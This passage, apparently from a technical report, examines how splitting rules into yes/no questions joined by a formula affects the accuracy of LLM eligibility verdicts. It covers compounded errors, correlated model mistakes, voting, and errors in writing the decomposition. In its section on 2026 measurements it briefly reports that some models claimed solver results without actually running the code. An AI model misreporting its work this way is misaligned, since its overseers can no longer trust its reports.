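| All three | yes | 0.981 |

The differences come from how many single mistakes can change the verdict. When all three conditions hold, no single mistake can change it. When only A holds, a mistake on A can, and the chance of a right verdict is about 90%. When only B holds, a mistake on either A or C can, and the chance drops to about 82%. A developer can find these weak points by examining the formula before running any model.

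### Long lists of requirements

Suppose a benefit has ten requirements joined by "and", and the model answers each question with 95% accuracy. An applicant who meets all ten is approved only if every answer is right, which has probability 0.95¹⁰ = 0.599. An applicant who fails exactly one is wrongly approved only if the model gets that requirement wrong and the other nine right, which has probability 0.05 × 0.95⁹ = 0.032. The verdict for this applicant is therefore right with probability 0.968.

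The office would wrongly refuse about 40 of every 100 applicants who qualify and wrongly approve about three of every 100 who don't. A rule with ten alternatives joined by "or" has the opposite problem and approves about 40 of every 100 people who meet none of them. Adjusting the threshold for each question can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

In about 37 of 100 cases where the applicant fails one requirement, the refusal is correct but the trace lists as failed a requirement that the applicant meets. The office would then give that person a wrong reason, either alone or alongside the right one.

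Hospitals that match patients to clinical trials have a similar problem. According to *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models* (2025), requiring patients to meet every criterion often excludes people who may still be eligible. Wrong answers are probably only part of the cause, since the review also notes that some of these patients would qualify under fewer, more practical constraints.

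Some direct evidence supports multiplying the accuracies. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a standard questionnaire for finding bias in clinical trials. Some of its questions apply only after certain earlier answers, and the model should otherwise mark them "not applicable". Gemini 3.1 Pro made this choice correctly 98.88% of the time. Multiplying that accuracy across ten such questions predicts a perfect set in 89.35% of assessments, and the actual figure was 88.99%. Two weaker models produced fewer perfect sets than predicted, 8.80% instead of 11.90% and 0% instead of 2.17%. One reason may be that some questions were harder than others, which makes a perfect set less likely than the average accuracy suggests. The test measured only whether the models followed the questionnaire's branches, so their answers about the trial could still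 be wrong.

### How accurate the answers must be

If n conditions joined by "and" all hold and each answer has accuracy p, the verdict is right with probability pⁿ. To beat direct prompting with accuracy d, p must be greater than the n-th root of d. With five conditions and 80% direct accuracy, p must be greater than about 95.6%.

| Conditions | Needed to beat 80% | Needed to beat 90% |
|---|---|---|
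| 2 | 89.4% | 94.9% |
| 5 | 95.6% | 97.9% |
| 10 | 97.8% | 99.0% |
| 20 | 98.9% | 99.5% |

These figures apply when every condition holds. If one of the five fails, even answers chosen by coin flips give the right verdict 97% of the time, because the verdict is wrong only when all five flips come up "yes". A test set full of ineligible applicants can therefore make a useless system look excellent, so developers should measure accuracy separately for cases that meet the rule and cases that don't.

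Direct prompting faces the same seemingly severe requirements. A model that reads the whole rule must also get every condition right, and it must combine the conditions correctly. Only testing both methods on the same cases can show whether separate questions are enough of an improvement.

### The test from 2021

Saeidi and colleagues ran such a test on QA4PC ("Question Answering for Policy Compliance"), a dataset of question trees they wrote for government policies. Because people wrote the questions and formulas, the dataset nearly meets the assumption that only the answers can be wrong. A third team member reviewed 50 of the trees and disagreed with four.

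The test set has 133 policies and 1,099 cases, with about three questions per case. For the direct method, RoBERTa read a policy and a case together and chose "yes", "no" or "not enough information". For the other method, RoBERTa answered each question about the case, and the formula produced the verdict. The team trained both versions on cases from other policies, so neither had seen the test policies. In a second round, they trained each version on a general dataset that suited its method and contained no government policies. The scores average the accuracy for the three verdicts, so guessing would give about 0.33.

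| Training data | Whole policy at once | Questions and formula |
|---|---|---|
| Other government policies | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| General datasets | 0.37 | 0.59 |

Decomposition also needed less training data. It reached 0.60 with 500 training cases, while the direct method was still at 0.40 with more than 1,000.

RoBERTa's individual answers scored 0.68, slightly below the verdicts. If a verdict depended on getting three such answers right, it would be right only about 31% of the time, though this is a rough comparison because the scores are averages over three kinds of answer. The verdicts did much better because many of the wrong answers didn't affect them. For example, in a housing benefit policy with four questions, a correct "no" to the last one settles the case whatever the other three answers are. "Not enough information" was the hardest verdict, at 0.59, compared with 0.80 for "yes".

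Accuracy tended to fall as the number of questions in a policy rose, both with and without decomposition. Kendall's tau, which measures this trend on a scale from −1 to 1, with negative values indicating a fall, was −0.12 with decomposition and −0.17 without. That fits the idea that decomposition works better on complex policies, but the gap is small, and the team tested each trend separately, not the difference between them. On one policy with eight questions, decomposition averaged only 0.42.

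Two features of the test favored decomposition. It used logic that people had already worked out for each test policy, while the direct method had only the text. The cases also came from ShARC, whose annotators wrote many of them to match a given list of questions and answers, so the facts fit the questions better than they would in real applications. Some of the reference answers may also be wrong, since Erwin and colleagues later found ambiguous items in ShARC with questionable answers.

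The 25-point gap is now mainly of historical interest. RoBERTa, with about 125 million parameters, could barely apply an unfamiliar policy directly, whereas recent Claude models got 92% of the jurisdiction cases right when they applied the rule directly.

### People answering the same questions

The 2021 work also included a small experiment with people, and its result doesn't depend on any model. Two volunteers from outside the team judged 50 cases, each under a different policy. In one task, they read the policy and the case and chose a verdict. In the other, they answered the policy's questions about the case, and the formula produced the verdict.

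| | Whole policy | Questions and formula |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per case | 39 seconds | 27 seconds |
| Agreement on the verdict (Cohen's kappa) | 0.38 | 0.70 |

Cohen's kappa is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The volunteers said judging a whole policy was harder because they had to break it down in their heads. Writing a tree took 113 seconds and saved 12 seconds per case, so it made up for the time spent after about ten cases.

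The two volunteers' agreement was only 0.49 on the individual questions but rose to 0.70 on the verdicts, because they often disagreed about answers that didn't change the verdict. Agreement doesn't show that the verdicts were correct, since two people using a wrong formula would agree on the wrong verdict. With only two volunteers and 50 cases, the exact figures are uncertain, but the improvement is large and the volunteers' explanation for it is convincing.

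### Mistakes that come together

The calculations so far assume that errors are independent, but in practice they often share a cause. Suppose an application mentions both the applicant and a partner, and the model mistakes the partner's details for the applicant's. It may then get residence, age and income wrong at once.

Suppose that someone fails two of the ten requirements. If the model's answers are independent and 95% accurate, the probability of a wrong approval is about one in 600, because the model must get both of those requirements wrong and the other eight right. But if its mistakes all come from misunderstanding 5% of files so badly that it answers yes to everything, the probability is one in 20, because the same misunderstanding causes both mistakes.

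A shared cause of mistakes can also make the verdict more accurate. Suppose every applicant meets all ten requirements and the model gets each question wrong in 5% of files. If the mistakes all fall in the same 5% of files, the verdict is right 95% of the time, compared with about 60% if the mistakes are independent. Shared errors do the most harm where the formula relies on a correct answer to make up for a wrong one.

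Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two answers are wrong together. If e₁ and e₂ are the error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, then

P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).

If two answers have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.5% of cases. A correlation of 0.3 between the errors raises this to about 2.5%. The maximum is 5%, when the less accurate answer is wrong every time the more accurate one is. Gorbett and colleagues use the formula for two models judging the same claim, but it applies equally to one model answering two questions.

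Essay grading gives some idea of how strongly one model's answers about the same text move together. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this halo effect in scores for different traits of an essay. The median model's halo was 0.19 on one set of essays and 0.37 on another, while the human raters' values were between 0.36 and 0.59. These figures depend heavily on the method of calculation, and an earlier comparison in the same work made the models look worse than some of the human raters. A model's judgments of the same text influence or resemble one another, but a human caseworker's may be no more independent.

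### Different models, same mistakes

A natural way to deal with unreliable answers is to ask three models and take the majority answer. If each model has accuracy p and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. When p is 90%, this is 97.2%, which raises the chance of a right verdict in Dustin's case from 0.829 to 0.946. For the applicant with ten requirements, where p is 95%, the chance rises from 0.599 to 0.930. But if the models always make the same mistakes, the majority is no better than one model. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports a case close to this extreme, in which three models predicted share prices. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected if their errors had been independent.

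Different models also often make the same mistakes when they judge text. Rao and Callison-Burch expected the decision model Jev to make different mistakes from language models that reason before they answer. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets with graded criteria and compared them with the answers of three language models. Of the 252 answers, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. To estimate how many would match by chance, they measured how often each model gave that answer on other texts with the same criterion and correct rating. This rate was 50.3%. The result barely changed when the models judged a whole rubric at once, reasoned for longer or came from a more expensive tier.

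Some of these errors are debatable. On the datasets with several human raters, the raters had disagreed about 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. Rao and Callison-Burch also suspect that raters followed conventions that the written criteria leave out. Benefit offices have similar conventions, and if the rule doesn't mention them, every model that reads it is likely to miss them. The overlap was smaller for another decision model, Perplexity's Decider. The language models repeated 44.4% of its confident errors about yes/no criteria for medical chatbots, compared with an expected 24.8%. A second model could still have corrected more than half of those errors.

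If the errors of n models have an average correlation of ρ, the models are equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent models. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones.

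A majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0% of Kohli's items, but it would have been right on about 94% if the models' errors had been independent. Weighting the votes more cleverly closed at most 11% of that gap. The best single model got 71.8%, and when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The right answers were set by the majority of 100 people, who were divided on many of the items. Clear questions about dates or addresses should therefore cause much less trouble.

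Majority voting also fell short on legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% right and the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that the more accurate ones had more strongly correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses, and found a correlation of 0.56 between their errors. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time.

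Choosing models that differ more reduces the correlation but often brings in more errors. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models and three versions of Gemini to the three models above, the average correlation fell to 0.19, but the majority's accuracy also fell, to 91.5%. On a second, harder dataset, the mixed group did best. Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families and read their judgments from their internal activity. With one method, pairing across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. For most rules, it is probably better to spend the money on a more accurate model than on extra models.

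### Asking the same question again

One can also ask the same model several times. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

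Their system makes a separate call for every move. The prompt contains the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returns the next move and the new position. The system keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each response is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

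pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

Suppose one response in 1,000 is wrong. Without voting, a million correct moves in a row are practically impossible. Requiring a lead of two votes would leave about one wrong move in the whole solution, while requiring a lead of three would reduce the chance of any wrong move to about one in 1,000. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, and completed the puzzle without an error.

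If the model answers each question with 95% accuracy, the same formula shows that a lead of three raises the chance of a right verdict on all ten requirements for a qualified applicant from 59.9% to 99.9%. This requires at least three calls per question and works only if p is above 0.5 for every question on every case. An average accuracy of 95% can mean that the model gets any question wrong at random one time in 20, or that it gets the same 5% of the questions wrong every time. Voting removes nearly all of the random errors but none of the consistent ones. If a model gives the wrong answer to a question 80% of the time, a lead of three makes the wrong answer win more than 98% of the time.

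Almost all the errors in the puzzle were slips. GPT-4.1 mini tried 10,000 random moves twice each and never got the same move wrong twice. Even so, a few moves were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The system discarded responses that were very long or in the wrong format, because they often came from confused reasoning. This made it less common for the first two votes on a move to both be wrong.

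Simpson and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 apply an invented spacecraft law that had exceptions to its exceptions. They repeated the seven cases it got wrong ten times each, and it got all 70 attempts wrong. They asked for the whole verdict at once, so the model may have erred in combining the conditions, which code would do if the law were split into simple questions. A month later, most of the seven errors had disappeared under the same model name.

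Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, also found stable errors on short factual questions. They counted an error as stable if the model's standard answer and 15 further samples were all the same wrong answer. Larger models made far fewer unstable errors than smaller ones, but about as many stable errors or slightly more. Repeating a question may therefore correct fewer errors as models improve.

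They also found that only 9.6% of one model's stable errors were stable errors for a second model, which seems to contradict the evidence that models share mistakes. This may be partly because a trivia question has many possible wrong answers, while a yes/no question has only one. Their test also requires both models to be wrong every time, which is stricter than both being wrong once. A different model may still be more useful than another sample from the same one.

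Voting is easier on the puzzle than on a written rule for several reasons. The prompt gives the strategy, so the model only has to carry it out. The position of the disks is complete, whereas case files have gaps. Every move also has one right answer that a program can check, so Meyerson and colleagues could measure the error rate in advance and choose k accordingly. No program can supply the answer to "Does the defendant have sufficient contacts with Oregon?" If the model reads "sufficient" too strictly, it will probably do so every time, and voting will only make that reading look more certain.

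Meyerson and colleagues say their result applies only to carrying out a known plan. They suggest rewording the prompt between votes so that an odd response to one phrasing doesn't decide the outcome. Rewording could also help with sub-questions if every version has the same meaning, but it can't supply a legal standard that the model doesn't know.

A developer can find out which kind of error is more common by asking each sub-question several times on a few dozen labelled cases. If the wrong answers vary between runs, voting will help. If they stay the same, the question probably needs a clearer definition or a person to answer it.

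Some errors can be detected without labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is below 72 and that it is above 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. When two models both accepted a false claim in their text answers, this check exposed the error in 30% to 78% of cases, depending on the dataset, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. In the remaining cases, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks the same as a consistent, correct answer. For sub-questions, the opposite should be written as a plain statement ("The customer has flown part of the trip" and "The customer has flown no part of the trip"), because negative questions confuse models enough to create contradictions even where the judgment was sound.

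## Where errors enter when a model writes the decomposition

These calculations assume that the questions and the formula are right, but they may be wrong when a model writes them. A wrong answer affects a single case, but a wrong formula gives the wrong verdict in every case where the mistake changes the result, and asking the questions again doesn't fix the formula.

*Policy Compliance Detection via Expression Tree Inference* (Kotonya, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022) includes a short policy that leaves room for many such mistakes. A benefit is open to "homeowners and renters" who have had physical damage and are in a county with a declared disaster. The policy needs four questions: whether the applicant is in such a county, has had physical damage, is a homeowner, and is a renter. The formula is "county and damage and (homeowner or renter)".

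### Six kinds of error

The table shows a possible mistake of each kind for this policy.

| Error | Example | Could better answers repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted condition | No question about the county | No |
| Invented condition | An extra question about whether the applicant lacks insurance | No |
| Changed meaning | "Was your home destroyed?" | Rarely |
| Misread connective or exception | "homeowner and renter" | No |
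| Wrong text | The damage question goes to a letter about a neighbour's house | Only in part |
| Silence taken for "no" | The applicant doesn't mention the county | Yes, if the formula accepts "unknown" |

When the formula is wrong, more accurate answers can make the results worse. Suppose a policy lets "homeowners and renters" apply, but the formula requires an applicant to be both. The "and" lists two groups that can apply, so it should become an "or" in the formula. With the wrong formula, a model that answers every question correctly will reject nearly everyone, while a less accurate model that answered yes to both questions would approve more of the people who qualify.

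If a question in the decomposition changes the policy's meaning, an answering model that also sees the policy may answer the question the policy's author intended instead of the one written. The verdict is then correct, but the trace contains a wrong answer, such as "yes" to whether a slightly damaged home was destroyed.

When a question goes to the wrong text, a correct answer about that text can be wrong for the case. A better model might detect that the letter is about someone else's house, but it can't find the applicant's own damage report if the program never supplies it. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* reports that splitting claims for fact-checking raised F1 by about six points on a dataset with evidence for each part, but lowered it by almost seven on another dataset without such evidence.

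People make many of the same mistakes as models. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) classifies errors in translating English into logic, drawing partly on a 2008 analysis of 604,000 wrong translations by students. These errors include swapped connectives, added or missing negations, and reversed conditions. Reversed conditions are especially dangerous in rules. "Applicants must live in the county" makes living there necessary, but a careless reader could take it to mean that everyone who lives there qualifies. The paper adds its own category for premises that the model never translates.

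### How far an exception reaches

Exceptions are harder to translate than "and" and "or" because the reader has to work out which part of the rule they limit. The invented spacecraft law that Simpson and colleagues used has a good example. Crew members need 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt from this, except on orbital missions. Anyone with 1,000 flight hours is always exempt. The right formula is

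"qualified or (60 or over and not orbital) or 1,000 hours".

Most of the models in the test treated the last exemption as if it depended on age. That reading corresponds to

"qualified or (60 or over and (not orbital or 1,000 hours))".

Under the second formula, a 25-year-old with 1,500 hours and no licence fails, although the law exempts her. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got this case wrong in all three attempts and Opus 4.6 in two of three. Both gave verdicts directly, without writing a formula, but a model that made the same error while writing the decomposition would build it permanently into the system. Prompting Opus 4.6 to consider exemptions independently didn't fix the problem. Across 68 cases, it reduced wrong rejections from seven to four but produced 20 wrong approvals.

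"Unless" is also easy to mistranslate. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which compiles such rules into logic, warns that it is tempting to read the word as an exclusive "or", meaning that exactly one of the two statements is true. Suppose a shop refunds purchases within 30 days unless the customer has opened the box, and a later clause refunds faulty goods in any condition. The exception limits only the 30-day refund, so a formula that treats an open box as ruling out every refund wrongly rejects a customer who has opened the box and found a faulty kettle.

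An exception is sometimes in a different paragraph from the one it limits. *Automating Defeasible Reasoning in Law* (2022) examines the professional conduct rules for lawyers in Singapore. One paragraph bars lawyers from executive posts in a business that materially interferes with their legal practice. Another applies "despite" that paragraph and "subject to" several others. "Subject to" limits the paragraph that contains it, but "despite" limits the paragraph it refers to, which contains no sign of the exception. A model that splits the first paragraph without seeing the second can translate every word correctly and still get the rule wrong.

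### An "and" that may mean "or"

The J.Crew blocker, a clause that keeps a borrower from moving intellectual property out of its lenders' reach, is a harder case because the rule's wording is misleading. It is one of the three rules in the Chain of Logic tests. According to the rule text, the clause "typically includes" a ban on transfers to an unrestricted subsidiary (one that the loan's restrictions don't bind) and a requirement to get the lenders' consent before a transfer to any subsidiary. Servantez and colleagues join the two conditions with "or" when they describe the task, which is correct because *LegalBench* counts a clause with one or both parts as a blocker.

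Whether the model joins the conditions with "and" or "or" can change the answer for ordinary clauses. The sample clause that Servantez and colleagues print bans transfers to unrestricted subsidiaries but doesn't mention consent, so it is a blocker under "or" but not under "and". The word "typically" in the rule suggests that it describes a usual blocker rather than requirements, but a Boolean formula has no symbol for "typically".

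The table shows how many of the task's 54 cases each model got right.

| Model | Direct prompting | Chain of Logic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47 | 51 |
| GPT-4 | 54 | 50 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 49 | 46 |
| Mistral (7B) | 33 | 34 |

GPT-4's accuracy fell from 100% to 92.6%. It may have copied the "and" into its formula and then rejected clauses with only one part. With direct prompting, it could have relied on what it had learned about such clauses instead of the literal wording. Servantez and colleagues don't test this explanation, and some of their results count against it. Three other methods that showed GPT-4 a worked example from a different rule each got 52 cases right, so the example alone might account for half the loss. GPT-3.5 improved with the same rule text. If one-part clauses are common in the test, a consistent "and" should also have caused GPT-4 to miss more than four cases. Reading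 GPT-4's formulas for the four cases it got wrong would settle the question.

Simpson and colleagues' later results on 27 of the cases are also suggestive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got only 16 right when it gave the verdict itself, but all 27 were right when it only extracted the facts and their engine applied the rule. The model could evidently recognise the parts of a clause, so its trouble was probably in applying the definition, and reading "and" literally would fit that pattern. But the team doesn't analyse the 11 errors, and it had seen the test cases while tuning the engine's version. Opus 4.7 got 26 right on its own and GPT-5.4 got 25, so strong models don't necessarily have this trouble.

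Whatever the cause, the formula makes the problem easy to find. A finance lawyer who saw "ban and consent" could correct the one wrong word before the formula was used on any case.

### Learning to write formulas from examples

Kotonya and colleagues made an early attempt to automate this work. They annotated 447 policies with questions and formulas and trained several small language models on this data. The first model broke a policy into simple sentences, the second selected the relevant ones, the third turned those into questions, and the fourth wrote the formula.

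Grammatical constraints kept the formula valid. After "Q0 and", for instance, the model could continue only with "not", an opening bracket or another question. It also had to use every question exactly once, which excluded some correct formulas, since a rule such as "at least two of these three" can't be written without repeating a question. The model also couldn't leave out a question that an earlier step had included by mistake.

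The table compares this method with simpler ones. The first column shows how often the model's formula was logically equivalent to the human-written one when the model received the human-written questions. The second shows verdict accuracy on QA4PC, averaged over the three possible verdicts, when the system wrote its own questions.

| Method | Equivalent formulas (%) | Accuracy of verdicts |
|---|---|---|
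| Most common formula for that number of questions | 47.4 | – |
| Hand-written patterns | 36.3 | 0.47 |
| Selecting a formula from the training set | 38.7 | 0.45 |
| Generating a formula | 62.7 | 0.47 |
| Whole policy at once | – | 0.44 |
| Human-written questions and formulas | – | 0.70 |

The 63% is less impressive beside the first row, which shows the result of guessing without reading the policy. Guessing works well because many of the policies are simple. About 43% of the policies in the training data needed only one question, and only 9% used both "and" and "or". The patterns did worse than guessing, although they followed sensible rules, such as joining bullet points with "and" after the word "must".

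Human judges were more generous and accepted 85 of the 96 generated formulas they judged, or 88%. They judged only policies for which the generated questions matched the human ones. QA4PC's test set has 133 policies, so the questions and formula were both right for about 64% of them.

The second column matters more. Automatic decompositions scored only 0.03 higher than reading the whole policy at once, so nearly all of the benefit disappeared when people no longer wrote the questions and formulas.

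### Voting on the formula

Erwin and colleagues replaced the trained models with prompts to a general language model. They call their system LDPC, for "logical decomposition for policy compliance". It takes a policy, a user's question, the user's account of their situation and any earlier conversation, and it works as follows:

1. A small model measures how similar the question is to the policy. If the similarity is below 0.25, the system replies that the policy is irrelevant.
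2. Llama 3 70B, Meta's open model, splits the policy into yes/no questions. Any question from the earlier conversation stays on the list. If there are five or more questions, the model checks each new one and removes those that aren't relevant.
3. The model writes several formulas that join the questions.
4. A program groups the formulas that are logically equivalent, chooses the largest group and keeps the shortest formula in it.
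5. RoBERTa answers the questions from the user's account, and three-valued logic produces a "yes", a "no" or a follow-up question.

For step 4, suppose the model writes "not (A and B)", "(not A) or (not B)" and "A and B". The first two look different but always give the same result, so they win by two votes to one. If the vote compared the text instead, each of the three answers would get one vote.

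The vote could rarely change the result, because all three formulas for an item were equivalent in 97.5% of the items that LDPC got right and in 87.4% of those it got wrong. Disagreement is still a useful warning, because LDPC was wrong on 58 of the 100 items where the formulas differed. But the model usually misreads a policy the same way each time, so sending every disagreement to a person would catch only about one in eight of LDPC's 460 errors in this comparison.

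### Was the measure too strict?

To choose a model, Erwin and colleagues ran two tests on 193 policies with human-written decompositions. In the first, the models received the questions and wrote only the formula. Llama 3 70B wrote an equivalent formula about 92% of the time, and the 8B version about 85%. In the second, the models wrote the questions as well. The three best models reached only 40% to 45%, and more worked examples in the prompt didn't clearly help.

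Joining the conditions was therefore much easier than finding them. If the larger model joined its own questions equally well, those questions matched the human decomposition for only about half the policies.

A model's decomposition can differ from the human one and still be correct. In the disaster policy, a model might ask "Are you a homeowner or a renter?" and write "county and damage and occupant". This formula uses three questions instead of the human version's four, so the two aren't logically equivalent, but they give the same verdict for every applicant. A test of logical equivalence can also accept a wrong decomposition. If the model asks whether the home was destroyed rather than damaged, its formula still has the right shape. Erwin and colleagues don't explain how they matched the models' questions to the human ones, so it is hard to tell how often either problem occurred.

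The ShARC results suggest that the first problem was common. LDPC gave the expected response to 79.0% of development items and 70.2% of test items, which would be surprising if most of its decompositions were useless. The best systems trained on thousands of ShARC examples scored 80.5% and 77.9%. The evidence is indirect because ShARC also gives credit for recognising an irrelevant policy and for realising that a follow-up question is needed.

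A fairer measure would be to run both decompositions on the same cases and compare the verdicts. The cases would have to include people who fail exactly one condition, since otherwise an omitted condition might never affect a verdict.

### An audit of 160 errors

Erwin and colleagues also checked a random sample of 160 of LDPC's 470 errors on the development items to find which step had failed.

| Step | Share of errors (%) |
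|---|---|
| Writing the formula | 29 |
| Answering the questions | 28 |
| Writing the questions | 19 |
| Judging whether the policy was relevant | 5 |

The formula caused the most errors, even though Llama 3 had written formulas very well in the earlier test. The two sets of items differ, and in the full system the model also had to work with its own questions. Better answers could have fixed some of the 28%, but not the errors in the questions or the formula.

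In 36% of the sample, LDPC's response was arguably correct and the reference answer was doubtful. Some of these items are also counted in the table, so the shares can't be added. If the sample is typical, accepting these responses would raise LDPC's score on the development items from 79% to about 87%.

Many of the doubtful items involved facts that the user hadn't stated. Under one policy, the US Small Business Administration offers disaster help to repair or replace a primary residence or personal property. LDPC generated a question about whether the user needed to repair or replace their primary residence. The reference answer was based on the assumption that they did, although nothing in their account established it. Another policy exempts items sold to charity from tax. LDPC's questions about whether the buyer was an eligible charity were always marked wrong against the reference answers.

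### What silence means

Erwin and colleagues connect these disputes to the *closed-world assumption*, under which anything the available facts don't establish is false. The assumption is reasonable for a complete record. If an airline's database lists every insurance policy it has sold and lists none for a booking, the passenger didn't buy insurance from the airline. The assumption is unsafe for a person's account of their situation, because people leave out things they don't know are relevant.

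ShARC's reference answers for the disaster and charity policies are based on the opposite assumption, that a condition the user doesn't mention is met. That can be sensible in conversation, since someone who asks about charity sales is probably selling to a charity, but an official about to grant an exemption would want to ask whether the condition is met.

Treating a missing answer as "no" can lead the program to conclude "yes" when a rule contains "not". Suppose the National Insurance rule is "52 weeks or less and not (employer in the EEA)", and a person who has been abroad for ten weeks hasn't said where their employer is. The closed-world assumption makes "employer in the EEA" false, "not" reverses this, and the program concludes that the person must keep paying under this rule. A decomposition should therefore specify what a missing answer means for each question, and for most questions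 about people it should mean "unknown".

### Evidence from fact-checking

Fact-checkers also split texts into parts, and the errors they make are better documented. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, studied systems that split a text into claims, search for evidence on each, judge each claim and combine the results. They looked at texts that the system judged correctly as a whole but wrongly after splitting, and identified four kinds of error:

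- **Omission.** The statement that other countries had proved the US drug regulator wrong to withdraw approval of hydroxychloroquine became several claims, including "Other countries have proved something." The parts no longer mentioned that the regulator was wrong.
- **Ambiguity.** A sentence about the discovery of the tuberculosis bacterium produced the claim "The bacterium was discovered in 1882", which doesn't identify the bacterium.
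- **Over-splitting.** A chatbot's answer about a fighter jet produced separate claims that it was an AI language model and couldn't make subjective statements.
- **Altered meaning.** A false statement that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank became claims that they did not. A checker would find these true and might then accept the original.

Two of these match errors in the earlier table. An ambiguous question could lead to a changed meaning or the wrong text. Over-splitting matters for rules mainly because each extra question adds a chance of a wrong answer. The fact-checking list doesn't include misread connectives because a text is normally acceptable only if all its claims are, so every connective is an "and".

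A model can also omit the relationship between facts. One sentence said that France had cancelled the visas of 183 Pakistanis because Imran Khan had criticised President Macron. The parts covered the cancellations but not the reason. The same could happen to the jurisdiction rule if a model asked whether the defendant had contacts with the state and whether there was a claim, but not whether the claim arose from those contacts.

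The errors depended on what the prompt asked for. FactScore, a method designed to produce the smallest possible facts, split too much. VeriScore, which keeps only claims that a checker can verify, left more out. GPT-4o classified the errors, and its labels matched human labels in 83 of 100 sampled cases.

Hu and colleagues then asked the model to find and repair these errors. The table shows *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on true texts and the accuracy on false texts, with GPT-4o mini as the checker.

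| Texts | Not split (%) | Split by FactScore (%) | After repair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political claims | 58.4 | 58.1 | 58.6 |
| ChatGPT answers | 65.3 | 57.9 | 67.0 |
| Bing Chat answers | 54.6 | 49.9 | 56.7 |

Bad splitting had lowered accuracy on the chatbot answers, and repairing the splits turned that loss into a small gain. This suggests that the bad splits had caused much of the loss.

Hu and colleagues describe the trade-off with a simple model. Let A(k) be the checker's accuracy on a text of complexity k. The whole text has complexity k₀, and the parts have a lower complexity k₁. Let e be the share of accuracy that poor search results cost when the text is whole, and E the share that searching and splitting together cost when it is split. Splitting helps if

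A(k₁) × (1 − E) > A(k₀) × (1 − e).

For example, suppose the checker is 90% accurate on short claims and 80% on whole texts, and e is 5%. The right-hand side is then 76%, so splitting helps only if E is below about 16%.

One experiment varied both the length of the text and the number of parts it was split into. For texts of five sentences, F1 rose from 0.75 without splitting to 0.86 with three or four parts, then fell to 0.79 with nine. For single sentences, it fell from 0.94 to 0.85 as the number of parts rose from one to nine. The effect of splitting also depended on the checker. On short claims from Wikipedia, FactScore's splitting raised a weak checker's balanced accuracy from 54.8% to 56.9% but lowered a stronger one's from 80.0% to 71.1%.

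Fact-checking has a disadvantage that rules don't, because every new text needs a new split and nobody has time to review them all.

### Measurements from 2026

Much stronger models have replaced Llama 3, so the best ones can probably now do much better than its 40% to 45%. The closest recent measurements come from related tasks.

*Rethinking Decomposition* (2026) tested systems that answer questions by writing database queries. People judged 96.9% of 258 generated sub-questions to be valid. Most of the remaining difficulty was in joining the partial queries without losing the meaning of the original question. In LDPC, by contrast, writing the questions was the harder part. One reason may be that LDPC's test counted an omitted condition as a failure, whereas a sub-question can be valid even if the set is incomplete. Joining queries is also more complicated than writing "and" or "or" between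 letters.

Models still invent conditions in legal work. *Know Your Limits* (2026) had models translate legal text into logic and found that they added assumptions with no basis in the source, for example about harm or about duties that continue after a contract ends. Some models also reported results that matched a solver's without having run the code. Calling the solver outside the model prevents this, but the model can still add assumptions. Extra questions can also cause errors, even when they are accurate. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), a study of numerical claims, splitting the claims lowered accuracy mainly because some sub-questions were about side issues and drew the model's reasoning away from the main point.

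A perfect test score can hide a misread rule. Simpson and colleagues' engine got all 56 of their cases on the Life in the UK test requirement right, but code had calculated the expected answers from the team's own formula for that requirement. An immigration solicitor had approved the formula, which is a safeguard, but any mistake she missed would have been in both the engine and the answer key.

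Models are fairly good at spotting errors that appear in the written text. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) turns sentences about who may do what into formal permissions and duties, then uses a model to check whether the original sentence states each one. The researchers inserted 650 errors, such as a wrong person or action, and the model caught 94.6% of them. It caught 98.3% of wrong resources but only 86.7% of wrong actions. The inserted names had no words in common with the right ones, so natural mistakes may be harder to catch.

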